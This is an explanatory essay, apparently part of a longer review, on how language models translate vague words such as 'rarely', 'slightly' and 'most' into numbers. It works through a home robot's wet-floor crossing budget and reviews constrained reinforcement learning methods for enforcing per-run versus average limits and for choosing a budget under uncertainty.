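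*From Word Models to World Models (2023)* describes a language model that translated sentences about mugs, cans and bowls on a table into program code. It wrote "only a few" as "≤ 3", although the researchers had given it no example with that phrase. When they sampled its translations with more randomness, "most" sometimes became "more than half" and sometimes "more than 80%". If an owner says "go round the wet floor on most trips", the first reading allows up to 49 crossings in 100 trips and the second allows up to 19. The researchers considered the translations reasonable but didn't compare them with people's answers. They report the variation for "most" but not for "only a few".

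### From "slightly" to "drastically" in 6,620 runs

The experiment closest to the wet-floor problem required a model to act on a vague word rather than explain it. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since superseded. The model set the share of working time that architects spend on innovation, one of three tasks whose shares had to add up to 100 per cent. Instructions asked for changes such as "slightly more" or "drastically more" time on innovation. The model responded by sending a number to a tool, and ordinary software calculated the consequences.

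Tabach tested ten words, running each combination of word and starting point 30 times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Including a few control runs, the total was 6,620. The results below are for the lower temperature, which removes most of the randomness.

When the instruction didn't mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50 per cent in every run, so an owner's choice among them made no difference. "Moderately" gave 45 per cent, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as a call for restraint. The five stronger words gave higher numbers, as they should, between 60 and 70 per cent.

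The 50 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction didn't give the current amount, which anyone would need to work out "slightly more". Tabach also had no control that asked for "more" without an intensity word, so the model may give 50 per cent for any such request.

In the other main condition, the instruction gave the starting share, which ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Tabach measured how much of the variation in the final shares was associated with the starting share and how much with the word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were 0.782 for the starting share and 0.079 for the word. The two figures come from separate tests, so they shouldn't be added together.

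That comparison exaggerates how unstable the words are. Suppose a model always added 5 percentage points for "slightly" and 10 for "significantly". Starting from 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, it would end at 5 or 10, 30 or 35, 55 or 60, and 80 or 85. The starting share would explain nearly all of the variation in the final shares, even though each word had a fixed meaning.

The size of the increases is better evidence that the words lost their differences as the starting share rose. When innovation started at 0 or 5 per cent, the five stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than the five weaker ones. When it started at 50 per cent, the gap was 5 points. At 75 per cent there was no gap, because all ten words had a median of 80 per cent. "Slightly" and "drastically" therefore both added 5 points, although the share could have risen by 25.

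At 89 per cent, the model left the share unchanged in 121 of 300 runs and replied only in text, usually pointing out that the shares had to add up to 100. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change, and "dramatically" did so in one of 30 runs. But "drastically", which means almost the same as "dramatically", led to a change in 28 of 30. The weaker words always produced a small increase.

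A system that sets budgets would need to handle replies that contain an explanation instead of a number. If an owner asks for a much stricter limit and gets such a reply, the old budget stays in force, and a new robot may have no budget at all.

The results varied more at the higher temperature, but the pattern stayed the same. The model reproduced exact numbers perfectly in the control runs, so the tool wasn't distorting its answers.

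Tabach studied one model and one task, and all the words asked for increases. The results are more relevant to an owner who wants to adjust a budget than to a limit such as "only rarely", which sets a ceiling. But Tabach didn't test decreases, such as "cross slightly less often". The experiment also had no human participants, and people might merge some of the same words, as the German students did with "occasionally" and "sometimes".

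### How close the numbers come to people's

The closest evidence on "rarely" is about "rare" side effects. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots to put numbers on ten words, using messages written like patients' questions. The table compares the chatbots' answers to calmly worded questions about mild conditions with averages from the earlier review of human studies.

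| Word | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| Common | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

The models' figures were within about 5 percentage points of people's for "likely" and within 3 for "unlikely", but for "rare" they were all lower than people's. Out of 1,000 chances to cross the wet floor, the models' figures would allow between 16 and 60 crossings, while the human average would allow 100. With only 10 chances, the human average gives a budget of one crossing, but each model's figure gives less than one, so a program that rounds down would set the budget at zero and forbid crossing altogether.

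The models also gave different numbers for the same word. Gemini's number for "common" was about four times Claude's, so a manufacturer that switched models could change an owner's limit even if the order stayed the same.

Without special instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no number in about 93 per cent of their answers, and Claude gave none in 31 per cent. To get the figures in the table, Jackson and colleagues told the models that they must give a single probability. A form with a required "budget" field would also force a model to give a number.

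Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found a closer match in a larger comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They asked 19 models to rate eleven probability expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

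Most of the models' other numbers were somewhat higher than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals are 84 for people and 91 for models. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word, as people do. Weak evidence suggested that the models inflated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. That would make limits too loose, because limits mostly use words for low values.

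The two studies seem to conflict over "possible", which the chatbots in the medical study put at 30 per cent on average, below the human figure. But Petridis and colleagues gave the word by itself, while the chatbots were answering questions about health. The general upward shift does not contradict the low figures for "rare" either, because "rare" was not among the eleven expressions. Applying one correction factor to all vague words would therefore make some estimates worse.

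### Why "very likely" can come out at 36 per cent

Another 2026 paper, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues), reports much larger differences. It gives GPT-4o's value for "very likely" as 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and its value for "likely" as 0.000, compared with 0.655. If 0.000 were GPT-4o's definition of "likely", the word would mean "impossible".

GPT-4o answered science questions and described its confidence in words. A program then fitted a number to each phrase, choosing the one that best predicted whether the answers were correct. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives 100 answers, each with "very likely" as its only confidence phrase. If 36 are correct, the fitted value is about 0.36, regardless of what number the model would give if asked what "very likely" means.

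Duan and colleagues' method can't separate what a phrase means to a model from the model's overconfidence, although they interpret their results as a difference in meaning. A weather forecaster who says rain is "very likely" before a dry day may still know that the phrase means about 85 per cent. The low value for GPT-4o could likewise come from overconfidence about science questions. A value of exactly zero for "likely" probably means that the phrase appeared in few answers or mostly in wrong ones.

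The study by Petridis and colleagues is the better guide for setting a budget, because the model there has to turn a word into a number, as it would with an owner's order. The fitted values are more relevant to what a robot tells its owner. If the robot says it will "very likely" finish with two crossings, the owner should check how often such forecasts have been right.

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a similar risk in ordinary conversation. A model might use "likely" to mean 80 per cent, while the reader takes it to mean about 65. The underlying study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English probability words but not on others.

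### Reading a word, choosing a word and judging a word

A robot might use the same model to turn "rarely" into a budget, to describe that budget to the owner, and to judge whether the day's crossings were "rare". The model's three answers may be inconsistent.

Petridis and colleagues tested the first two by giving a model a number, asking for a word or phrase that described it, and then asking in a separate conversation what number that phrase meant. If a model describes 10 as "unlikely" and then gives "unlikely" a value of 20, the error is 10 points.

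GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, at 4.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Tabach's experiment, had an error of 15.0. Four smaller models had errors above 26, worse than the expected error of 25 from always answering 50. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few phrases can't describe every number exactly, but this accounts for at most about 2 of Haiku's 15 points. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family, so their successors may do better still. Haiku's poor result is a reason not to assume that larger models would treat "slightly" as it did.

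These errors are another reason for a robot to confirm its budget as a number instead of a word.

Wong and colleagues found a similar mismatch between choosing a quantity word and judging one. They tested five models that process both images and text, using the photographs that people had rated. They first measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "There are many apples in the image" as an answer to a question about the amount. For the best model, LLaVA-OneVision, these probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few", where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two of the models didn't distinguish between the quantity words at all.

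The researchers then asked the models to rate the same sentences from 0 to 100. Two models mostly failed to give a number. The other three usually gave a number near 0 or 100, as though each sentence were either right or wrong, and their ratings were unrelated to the probabilities from the first test. In a third test, the models chose among the sentences. One model, Molmo, distinguished between the words in this test, though it had not in the first.

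If the same thing happens with limits, a model could set a budget of 3 for "a few crossings" and later accept 6 logged crossings as "a few". The two designs need separate tests, because a test of how well the model sets budgets would not measure how well it judges crossings one at a time.

A model may also misjudge the amount in a picture before it chooses a word. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this error from errors in word choice. They showed 240 people and five models pictures of black squares and white circles, and asked each to choose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" and to estimate the share of shapes that were squares.

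The two models trained to reason step by step estimated the shares fairly accurately and ranked the words in roughly the same order as people did, but used them for different amounts. In all six languages tested, people used "most" most frequently when they thought 91 to 100 per cent of the shapes were squares. The reasoning models used it most frequently for 51 to 70 per cent, so more accurate estimates alone would not make a model use the words as people do. The three other models were worse at estimating, and GPT-4o often used "most" for less than half.

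### Asking again, or in other words

An owner who gives the same order on two days would expect the same budget. In Tabach's experiment, a quarter of the combinations of word and starting share produced more than one answer at the lower temperature, and 69 per cent did at the higher one. Storing the first reading as a rule keeps the budget consistent, but the stored number may still be an atypical answer.

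Averaging several readings reduces that risk but doesn't make the model's numbers match people's. Grok's answers for "rare" averaged 1.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If its answers are independent, the average of 25 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, but it would still be close to 1.6 per cent, far from the human average of 10 per cent.

Asking for an explanation has a similar effect. Petridis and colleagues found that most models answered more consistently when they had to give reasons, but answers differed more between models, and the upward shift remained. A few answers were badly wrong. In one explanation, the small model GPT-5.4 nano gave "impossible" a 90 per cent chance, apparently because it had reversed the scale. Reversing "rarely" in this way would allow a robot to cross the floor on nearly every trip, so a program should reject a budget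 for "rarely" that is higher than the one for "often".

Wording can also affect the number. In the photograph study, the models mostly stopped resembling people when the question changed from "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" to "How would you describe the image?" Petridis and colleagues used only one set of instructions for each task, and they note that different wording might have changed the bias they found.

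Some changes in wording should affect a budget. "I'm terrified of slipping, so cross only rarely" expresses more concern than "cross only rarely", and a person might well choose a stricter limit for it. Jackson and colleagues found that anxious wording or a more serious condition significantly changed the number the model gave in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. The study had no human answers to the same messages, so it is harder to say whether those changes were sensible.

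Kejriwal reports that replacing "he" with "she" in a prompt often made a model's estimates more rigid, and that switching from English to Chinese often shifted them. The shift between languages may partly reflect real differences in usage, but an owner's limit shouldn't depend on a pronoun. Engineers can check for these effects by giving the model several versions of the same order and comparing the budgets.

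A model's own judgment of a statement can also affect how it reads vague words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, tested whether models can judge another person's certainty without mixing in their own view of the statement. According to Petridis and colleagues, the models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement true than when they didn't, and the effect was much larger than in people. A model might make a similar mistake with a limit. If it treats a little water on the floor as harmless, it could read "only rarely" more loosely than a worried owner intends.

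### Matching the average or matching the owner

Most of these studies score a model against a human average, which poorly predicts what any one owner means by a word. If the German students' answers for *selten* ("rarely") followed a bell curve, a model that always gave their average of 18.5 in 100 would be within 3 points of only a little over a third of those answers.

Speakers can even disagree about which of two vague words means a larger share. Montero and colleagues found that some Catalan speakers consistently used *uns quants* ("a few") for smaller shares than *alguns* ("some"), while others did the reverse. Across all the Catalan speakers, the two words covered the same range. One of the reasoning models used *uns quants* for smaller shares than *alguns*, and it ordered the matching words in other languages the same way. Its ordering in Catalan is therefore the opposite of how some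 speakers use the words.

A model might do better if it had a record of what the owner had accepted or refused before. Petridis and colleagues left out the speaker to study the words alone, and Tabach started every run without memory of earlier ones, so their results don't show how well a model can adapt to one owner.

### No test of "rarely" as an enforced limit

No published experiment seems to have had a model convert "rarely" into a limit that a machine then enforced. Tabach's experiment comes closest, because the model's number took effect without anyone reviewing it, but the instructions were to increase something. The medical study tested a word close to "rarely", but nobody acted on the answers.

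Engineers have tested the full process of turning words into numeric limits for computing services. A customer describes what a service needs, and a model writes targets that software can check, such as a maximum response time. Compared with plain prompting, the system in *Intent Engine (2026)* cut unsupported limits by 97 per cent, but wrong or missing values by only 61 per cent. Most of its remaining errors were in the values.

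Unlike "only rarely", those requests come with an answer key. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on 716 requests and instructed them to look up the value for a superlative in a record of the system's current state. A model can find the "lowest" figure in such a record, but no record of the house contains the owner's number for "rarely".

Researchers could test the robot with the same examples that training would require, each pairing a limit in an owner's own words with the number of crossings at which that owner would object. The model would set a budget from the sentence alone, repeating this several times for each of several wordings, and a counter would enforce the budget on sample days with different numbers of crossings. The researchers could then count how many acceptable crossings the counter blocked and how many unacceptable ones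 it allowed.

The test should also include a program that gives every "rarely" the same budget, such as 10 per cent of trips, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Its budget stays the same from run to run and when a pronoun in the sentence changes. A manufacturer would do better to use this fixed number unless the model's budgets come closer to what individual owners want.

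## What a misread budget costs, and how to choose one under doubt

A manufacturer that gives every "rarely" the same budget will get some owners' limits wrong. If the budget is too small, the robot leaves useful work undone. If it is too large, the robot cleans more of the house but makes crossings the owner didn't want.

### Why each extra crossing is worth less than the last

In the earlier example, a robot has five useful crossings, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points of reward. Its owner intends a limit of two crossings, but the program may enforce a different limit.

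| Budget enforced | Crossings made | Reward | Unwanted crossings | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | between 4 and 5 |
| 2 (intended) | 2 | 9 | 0 | between 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 1 | between 2 and 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The reward column leaves out the harm from unwanted crossings, so a manufacturer who judged budgets by reward alone would prefer 20. If each unwanted crossing does 6 points of damage, misreading the intended budget of 2 leaves the owner 4 points worse off when the program reads 1, 3 points worse off when it reads 3, and 12 points worse off when it reads 20. Reading 20 is an error 18 times as large as reading 3, but the loss is only four times as large because the robot runs out of useful crossings after five. In a house with 20 useful crossings, it would make 18 unwanted ones.

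The gains shrink because the robot uses a small budget for its best crossings first. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that extra budget never brings increasing returns in a constrained Markov decision process, even when actions affect one another. Their proof mixes two policies. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose between its best policies for budgets of 1 and 3, it averages two crossings and 8.5 points. The best policy for a budget of 2 must earn at least that much, and here it earns 9. The proof replaces the coin toss with a single policy that takes each action as often overall as the mixture does.

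The multiplier is the slope of this curve. Write $R(d)$ for the best reward under a budget of $d$, and $\lambda$ for the multiplier at that budget. At the price $\lambda$, no policy earns more after paying for its costs than the best policy for $d$ does. For any other budget $d'$, it follows that

$$R(d')\le R(d)+\lambda\,(d'-d).$$

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses the same step to study how the best reward changes with the budget. With $d=2$ and $\lambda=3.5$, the formula gives upper bounds of 5.5 points for a budget of 1 and 12.5 for a budget of 3, close to the true values of 5 and 12. For a budget of 20, it gives 72, but the true value is 15. The multiplier is therefore useful for estimating how a misreading affects reward only when the misreading is small.

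Mixing policies works only if the limit applies to the average. Suppose the robot has one job, worth 10 points, that requires crossing the wet floor and coming back. If no shift may exceed the budget, misreading a budget of 2 as 1 reduces the robot's earnings from 10 points to zero. Under an average limit of 1, the robot could do the job every second shift and average 5 points per shift.

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) studies this gap for a doctor ordering medical tests within a fixed spending limit. The best result under a per-run limit never exceeds the best under an average limit of the same size. The gap is at most $\lambda(c_2-c_1)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two policies being mixed, one on either side of the budget. For the robot's job, these costs are 0 and 2 and the slope $\lambda$ is 5, so the bound is 10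 points, while the actual gap is 5. The gap disappears when the budget is exactly 2. Some problems have no such jumps. For one class of planning problem, *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gains from a larger budget diminish even when the budget must be a whole number, and stop once the budget reaches about half the number of steps.

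### Budgets too large to matter or too small to meet

A budget has no effect if the robot would stay within it anyway. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) gives a simple test: if even the most expensive policy fits the budget, the multiplier is zero. A budget can fail this test and still have no effect. The robot could cross the wet floor a hundred times, but only five crossings are useful, so a budget of 20 doesn't constrain it. A multiplier of zero is a warning sign when the owner asked for a strict limit, although it can also mean that the task seldom requires a crossing.

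A budget can also be too small for any policy to meet. If the robot starts its shift across the wet floor from its charger, it must cross at least once, so it can't meet a budget of 0. In the standard training scheme, the penalty weight then rises at every update without limit, so engineers often cap it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, caps it at the largest tested value at which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of the reward it earns with no penalty. With a cap, though, the trained agent may exceed the budget without anyone having decided that it should.

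*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead relaxes limits that may be impossible to meet, weighing the reward against the limit during training. Relaxing a limit makes sense if a program guessed the number from "rarely". If the owner said "never", the robot should report that it can't comply, because loosening the limit would override the owner's decision.

### The right number, enforced on average

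Even when "at most twice" is correctly read as a limit of 2, a policy can break that limit in many runs if it is enforced only on average. A policy that crosses 0 times in half its runs and 4 times in the rest averages 2 crossings but breaks the owner's limit half the time. The highest possible violation rate is two-thirds, which a policy reaches by crossing 3 times in two-thirds of runs and never in the others, since each run over the limit uses at least three crossings.

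Training can favour such policies when some shifts offer more useful crossings than others. Under an average limit, the robot does best by crossing less on quiet days and more on busy ones. That might suit an owner who said "rarely", which can describe a rate over many days, but it doesn't suit one who said "at most twice a day".

Costs can also vary when every run starts under the same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that also applies to the robot. At each step the robot can either make a crossing, which earns 1 point and costs 1, or end the shift. If it has no memory of earlier crossings, its best policy under an average limit of $c$ is to cross with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For a limit of 2, that probability is 2/3, so the robot makes no crossings in a third of its runs, more than two in about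 30 per cent, or $(2/3)^3$, and at least five in about 13 per cent.

A robot that counts its crossings could cross exactly twice in every run and earn the same 2 points on average. In this example, a per-run limit doesn't lower the robot's average score as long as it can count. Without a count, the robot can be certain of obeying the limit only if it never crosses.

Randomness of this kind is common in the theory. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) describes the standard result that the best memoryless policy under an average limit may have to choose at random between two actions in one state, while acting predictably in all others. If the robot keeps returning to that state, this one random choice can make the total vary widely.

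Lowering the average cost doesn't necessarily remove the worst runs. *SHAPO* (2026) reports that, in tests on two simulated walking robots, its method and the standard ones all reduced the average cost, but only its method consistently reduced the cost of the highest-cost runs. Training can also overshoot a correct average limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes part of the problem to corrections that ignore how sharply cost responds to a change in the policy. The same correction can be too weak where cost barely responds and too strong where it responds sharply, so the *CSPO* method scales the correction to account for this.

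### Putting the remaining budget into the agent's state

To obey a per-run limit, an agent needs its remaining budget in its state, as Lamb and colleagues' agents had. Castellano and colleagues modelled each step as causing either one unit of damage or none. They proved that an agent that observes its surroundings and remaining budget can do as well under a per-run limit as one that remembers its whole history. A robot with a budget of 2 crossings therefore needs three versions of its plan, for 2, 1 and 0 crossings remaining. A $50 budget counted in cents would need 5,001 versions, so in practice a neural network takes the remaining amount as an input.

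Knowing the remaining budget helps only if the agent also knows what it will need later. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that makes an action safe:

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Bigl[\mathbf 1(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $s'$ ranges over every state that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbf 1(s,a,s')$ is 1 if that step could cause damage. The formula adds the damage from the next step to the least damage that must follow it, assuming the worst outcome each time.

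Suppose the robot must end its shift at the charger and its owner allows three crossings. To leave the charger's side, the robot needs at least two crossings left in its budget, one to go and one to return. After one round trip it has only one crossing left, so it must stay there, because a third crossing would strand it on the far side. The same calculation shows before training whether the starting budget is large enough.

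The calculation requires only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities, so it needs relatively little data. But it is too cautious. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that a dry route turns out to be wet, the formula counts it as a crossing. The calculation also misses any rare outcome that doesn't appear in the data.

A newer approach converts the total budget into a limit on each action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the remaining time:

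$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon},$$

where $B$ is the total budget, $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T$ is the length of the run, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A separate program blocks any action whose cost exceeds $\tau_t$ and substitutes a safer one. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may cost about 0.1. If the agent has spent 8 by the halfway point, each action may cost only about 0.04. The program tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic.

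In four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Tomashevskiy compared it only with the same driver without a safety program, so the result doesn't show that an adjustable limit works better than a fixed one. The guarantee also depends on accurate cost estimates and on a safe alternative always being available.

The method suits costs that build up gradually, such as the risk from driving close to other cars. It would work badly for whole events, such as crossings that cost 1 each, and a plain counter is better for those. With a budget of 2 and 500 steps, the first limit is 0.004, so the program would block every crossing until the last step.

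### Policies that accept a new budget without retraining

If an owner notices that the robot has been using a budget of 4 instead of 2, correcting it with an outside counter means changing one number. A policy trained for a single budget may need retraining, although one that takes the budget as an input doesn't.

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) describes an early policy of this kind. At each step, the policy receives a budget and chooses both an action and the budget for what follows. If two policies earn the same reward, the method selects the one with the lower cost. That tie-break would help when a misreading makes the budget far too loose, because a robot with a budget of 20 would still avoid crossings that add no reward.

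Yao and colleagues trained their policy on budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it on budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. Their method first learns how reward and cost depend on the budget, and uses this to estimate both for budgets it hasn't seen. It then calculates good actions for many budgets and trains one policy to reproduce them. The table shows the average amount by which policies exceeded the ten budgets not used in training, counting runs within budget as zero.

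| Simulated task | Yao and colleagues' method | Standard training with the budget as an extra input | Blend of policies trained for the two nearest budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving in a circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car moving in a circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone moving in a circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone flying between boundaries | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Four-legged robot running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

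The unseen budgets averaged 40, so an excess of 0.33 to 3.25 is small. But none of the budgets was below 10, and an excess of 3 would matter far more to an owner who meant to allow only two crossings. Supplying the budget as an extra input wasn't enough. Blending two policies worked best for the four-legged robot, with about 8 per cent less reward, but failed badly on one of the drone tasks.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents TREBI, a system that learns from recorded behaviour and aims to keep every run within a cost limit. TREBI plans the coming steps and steers the plan away from costs above the remaining budget. After the agent takes the first action, TREBI subtracts that action's cost from the budget before planning again. An owner can change the budget between runs and keep using the same recordings.

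TREBI's theory requires the recordings to contain enough runs within the new budget. If every recorded robot crossed ten times, TREBI could learn little about crossing twice. On simulated tasks, it mostly stayed within five budgets, whereas the older methods often exceeded the smaller ones by a wide margin.

Lin and colleagues also tried TREBI for ten days on a real advertising platform, where each advertiser set a target for return on investment. TREBI was designed to meet the target every time, but it missed it in 14.69 per cent of runs, compared with 18.66 to 22.94 per cent for four other methods.

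Later methods have had the most trouble staying within small budgets. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) switches between several trained policies according to the budget. With budgets of 30 or 60, its average cost stayed within the limit on 33 tasks, and an earlier method's did on 22. With budgets of 5 or 10, those counts fell to 18 and 11, respectively.

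*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a newer method that kept the average cost within budget on four navigation tasks where three of its competitors mostly exceeded it. On one of these tasks, the average was 0.97 of the budget with a standard deviation of 1.33, so it is a poor guide to whether any one run would comply. Staying within budget on average also meant much less reward on that task. The method scored 0.16, while a competitor that exceeded the budget by 68 per cent scored 0.53.

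Other researchers want agents to adapt to new tasks as well as new budgets. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy that takes its remaining cost budget as an input and learns a new task from recent experience, without any change to the network. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* points out that training such agents on one fixed budget leaves out some remaining budgets. If a run always starts with 15 and every event costs 5, the agent never experiences a remaining budget of 7. Training on a range of budgets covers more of these values.

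*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of budgets, and its method exceeded them only when they were close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to break the limit. One competing method averaged a cost of about 6 on a budget of 1. An owner who says "at most twice" needs the agent to stay within a budget this small.

### A rule for choosing between several readings

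An adjustable policy still needs a starting budget. Asking the owner may settle it, but the owner may be away or unable to say. If so, a program can list the budgets the owner might have meant, estimate how likely each is, and weigh the harm from a budget that is too loose against the harm from one that is too tight.

Let $D$ be the budget the owner wants and $d$ the budget the program sets. If each unit too loose costs the owner $a$ and each unit too tight costs $b$, the loss is

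$$L(d,D)=a\max(0,d-D)+b\max(0,D-d).$$

Now consider raising the budget from $d$ to $d+1$. If the owner wanted $d$ or less, this adds a loss of $a$. If the owner wanted more, it saves $b$. The increase is worth making as long as

$$b\,P(D>d)>a\,P(D\le d),$$

which is the same as $P(D\le d)<b/(a+b)$. The program should therefore choose the smallest budget for which

$$P(D\le d)\ge\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

This is the $b/(a+b)$ quantile of the possible readings. Retailers use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when demand is uncertain.

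Suppose "rarely" could mean 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 crossings a month, all equally likely. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the fraction is 0.5. The chance that the owner meant 3 or fewer is 40 per cent, and the chance that the owner meant 5 or fewer is 60 per cent, so the program should choose 5. If an unwanted crossing is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the fraction is 0.1 and the program should choose 1. The table gives the expected loss for each choice, with $b$ set to 1.

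| Budget | Expected loss if $a=1$ | Expected loss if $a=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | **6.8** |
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 5 | **5.2** | 14.8 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 109.8 |

When costs are equal, 3 is almost as good as 5, so a program loses little by being slightly cautious, but a careless choice is very expensive when costs are unequal.

The owner doesn't need to know the ratio of the costs precisely. With these readings, 5 is best when $a$ is between two-thirds of $b$ and one and a half times $b$. Above that range, 3 is best until $a$ reaches four times $b$, and then 1 is best. Knowing only that unwanted crossings are "much worse" than missed ones is probably enough to choose a budget.

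The quantile rule always picks one of the readings, whereas minimizing squared error gives their mean. The quantile rule is also less sensitive to extreme readings. The mean of the five readings is 7.8. If the largest were 200 instead of 20, the mean would rise to 43.8, but the quantile rule would still give 5 or 1.

The probabilities could come from surveys. For example, the German students' values for *selten* ("rarely") averaged 18.5 in 100. If those values follow a bell curve and an unwanted crossing is nine times as bad as a missed one, the rule gives a budget of about 10 in 100. This is only a rough starting point, since the students described coursework and weren't setting an upper limit. Asking one language model many times would be worse, because the spread of its answers measures its own consistency and is weak evidence of how much owners differ.

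### Where the quantile rule fails

The rule assumes that every missed crossing loses the same number of points, but the robot's crossings are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Suppose each unwanted crossing does a net 4 points of harm. If every useful crossing were worth the average of 3 points, the fraction would be 3/7 and the rule would give a budget of 5. With the actual values, a fourth crossing has a 60 per cent chance of being welcome and earning 2 points, an expected gain of 1.2, and a 40 per cent chance of being unwanted, an expected loss of 1.6. The robot should therefore stop at 3. When crossings differ in value, a program should make this comparison for each additional crossing instead of using one fraction.

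Harm from a loose budget may not grow steadily either. If a wooden floor is ruined the first time the robot exceeds a safe number, further crossings do no more damage. Suppose ruining the floor is a fixed loss of $H$ points, each missed crossing loses 1 point, and the robot uses its whole budget. With the same five readings, the best budget is 20 if $H$ is less than 8.5 and 1 if it is more. None of the readings in between is best for any $H$. A small error in estimating $H$ could therefore change the budget from the strictest reading to the loosest.

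When the damage is permanent, the program should start with the strictest plausible reading. An owner who finds the robot too cautious can raise its budget the next day and loses only the work it missed in the meantime, but nobody can undo the damage to the floor. The owner can also see the robot refuse tasks when the budget is too tight, but may not learn that it is too loose until the damage is done. This argument is much weaker for harm that is easy to repair, such as muddy footprints.

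The strictest plausible reading may be zero crossings. In the earlier example of an owner who chose "rarely" over "never", the chance that the owner meant a total ban was 1 in 31. With that estimate, the quantile rule forbids all crossings only when an unwanted crossing is at least 30 times as harmful as a missed one. The ratio may easily be higher if even one crossing could injure someone.

The list of readings can also be wrong. If it leaves out 0, the rule can't choose 0, however large $a$ is. Readings with different time windows are easy to include, since "twice per room" in a house with six rooms becomes 12 crossings per shift. Readings that differ on what counts as a crossing are harder to include. If "crossing" might mean a step onto any wet patch or a trip across the hall, either definition can be the stricter one, depending on the day, so the readings don't fit on a single scale.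 The program would have to calculate the losses for sample days under each definition.

Finally, the rule assumes that the robot keeps to the chosen budget. Caution leads to budgets of 0, 1 or 2, which trained policies have the most trouble meeting. If a policy given a budget of 1 averages a cost of 6, choosing 1 over 3 hardly matters. For limits this small, it is safer to have an outside counter block further crossings once the budget is used up.
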